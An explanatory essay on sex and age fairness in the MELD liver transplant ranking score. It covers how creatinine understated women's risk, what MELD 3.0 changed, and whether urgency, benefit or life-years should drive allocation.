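The United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by urgency since 2002, using the *Model for End-stage Liver Disease* (MELD). MELD uses blood tests to predict a patient's risk of dying within three months. Scores range from 6 to 40, with higher scores for sicker patients. MELD doesn't account for how long a patient would live after a transplant.

One of the tests measures *creatinine*, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests kidney failure, which makes death more likely. But women have less muscle than men on average and produce less creatinine, so a woman can have worse kidney function than a man with the same level. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* calls creatinine the main cause of the sex difference in access to transplants. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an estimate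 that MELD understated women's risk by up to 2.4 points.

MELD failed sufficiency, because women were more likely to die than men with the same score. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women on the waiting list had 30% higher odds of death than men. Women also received transplants at a 9% lower rate than men before MELD and at a 14% lower rate afterwards. MELD thus seems to have widened an existing gap, although the *GEMA-Na* study states that MELD created it.

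Suppose a man with a creatinine level of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre and a woman with a level of 1.2 have equally poor kidney function. If their sodium levels are normal, creatinine adds 9.57 × ln(creatinine) points to the older score, so the woman gets 2.1 fewer points than the man.

MELD 3.0, which replaced the older score in July 2023, added sex and a blood protein called albumin. The terms that involve sex or creatinine are

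1.33 × F + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine),

where F is 1 for women and 0 for men. Albumin levels above 3.5 count as 3.5, so the last term is zero for patients with normal albumin. For two such patients, the difference in the example shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.2. It does not disappear, partly because the new formula puts more weight on creatinine. The formula also counts creatinine levels above 3.0 as 3.0, whereas the old limit was 4.0. Di Napoli and colleagues note that this lowers the most points a patient can get for creatinine by only about one.

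Ignoring sex put women at a disadvantage in ranking patients for liver transplants, whereas European insurers may not charge women more because they are women. Using sex in the ranking also requires defining it. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, describe a new field in American transplant records, "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", which is separate from birth sex. This matters for transgender patients, for whom the two may differ.

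### Has MELD 3.0 helped?

In simulations by its developers, Kim and co-authors, MELD 3.0 reduced deaths on the waiting list by less than 1%, from 7,850 under the old score to 7,788. The new score moved about 15% of women into a higher risk category. The *Validation* study describes these changes as correct reclassifications and puts the figure for men at 4%.

Di Napoli and colleagues compared 11,463 patients who joined the list in the year before the change with 15,619 who joined afterwards. The table shows the share who survived 180 days on the list.

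| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MELD 3.0 | 92.94% | 93.89% | 0.95 points |
| After MELD 3.0 | 92.26% | 92.77% | 0.51 points |

They correctly conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the gap, but in their figures the gap nearly halved because survival fell more among men than among women. The margins of error are wide enough that this change could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether the new score worked.

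The gap is harder to interpret because the researchers stopped following patients (censored them) on the day they left the list, whatever the reason. Some patients leave because they have become too ill for a transplant, and the *Validation* study found that women's risk of this was 10% higher than men's. The comparison leaves out deaths soon after removal, so it may understate women's disadvantage. An extra point or two should also help women mainly by getting them a liver sooner, which survival among people still waiting measures only indirectly.

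Even with a more accurate score, many donated livers would be too large for smaller women, and patients with liver cancer, most of whom are men, could still get extra MELD points. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two additional points for the shortest 8% of women would be enough to reduce their mortality. Kim and co-authors considered height but found that sex had a larger and more consistent effect, so a tall woman gets the same 1.33 points as a short one.

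### Urgency, benefit and life-years

The British dispute arose largely from the five-year limit on predicted survival, which would favour older patients even if every prediction were perfect. Including or excluding a protected attribute would not resolve that dispute. In the United States, the problem was instead that the score estimated women's risk inaccurately, and adding a protected attribute reduced the error.

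The case for ranking by *urgency* is that the sickest patients cannot wait. The British Liver Trust adds that urgency is easy to understand and that doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant. But some of the sickest patients do not live long after a transplant. The matching fairness criterion is sufficiency, which requires that patients with the same score have the same risk of death, whatever their sex or age. MELD 3.0 comes closer to meeting this criterion for men and women. As with COMPAS, a score can have a similar concordance index for each group without meeting it.

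Di Napoli and colleagues want to apply the same reasoning to age, which MELD does not use. They found that the hazard of death was 3.5 times as high for patients aged 65 and over as for those aged 18 to 35. Adding age would make the score more accurate, but it would also move livers from younger to older Americans, a shift that critics in the UK object to.

Ranking by *benefit* avoids giving a liver to someone it would barely help. Sufficiency then requires that patients with the same score gain the same amount of time on average in every group. This is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how long the same patient would live both with and without the transplant. An auditor can test the two survival models separately, but the patients who received transplants may differ from those who did not. A score that satisfied sufficiency for five-year gains could still violate it for lifetime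 gains, just as the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was calibrated for costs but not for illness.

Ranking by *life-years gained* removes the time limit and applies sufficiency to a patient's whole remaining life. Its supporters can argue that a death at 25 takes away more years of life than a death at 62, and the patient group in 2015 added that young people have not yet had the chance to live their lives. But the predictions would have to extend decades beyond most of the available data. The rule would also put people with other life-shortening conditions near the bottom of the list, even if they were about to die.

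None of these rules implies demographic parity, since need and expected gains vary with age. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a health system could add a constraint so that the age distribution of recipients roughly matches what society considers fair. They prefer this to dropping age from the score. If older patients are more likely to die than younger ones with the same test results, a needs-based score without age would understate older patients' risk, as MELD did for women.
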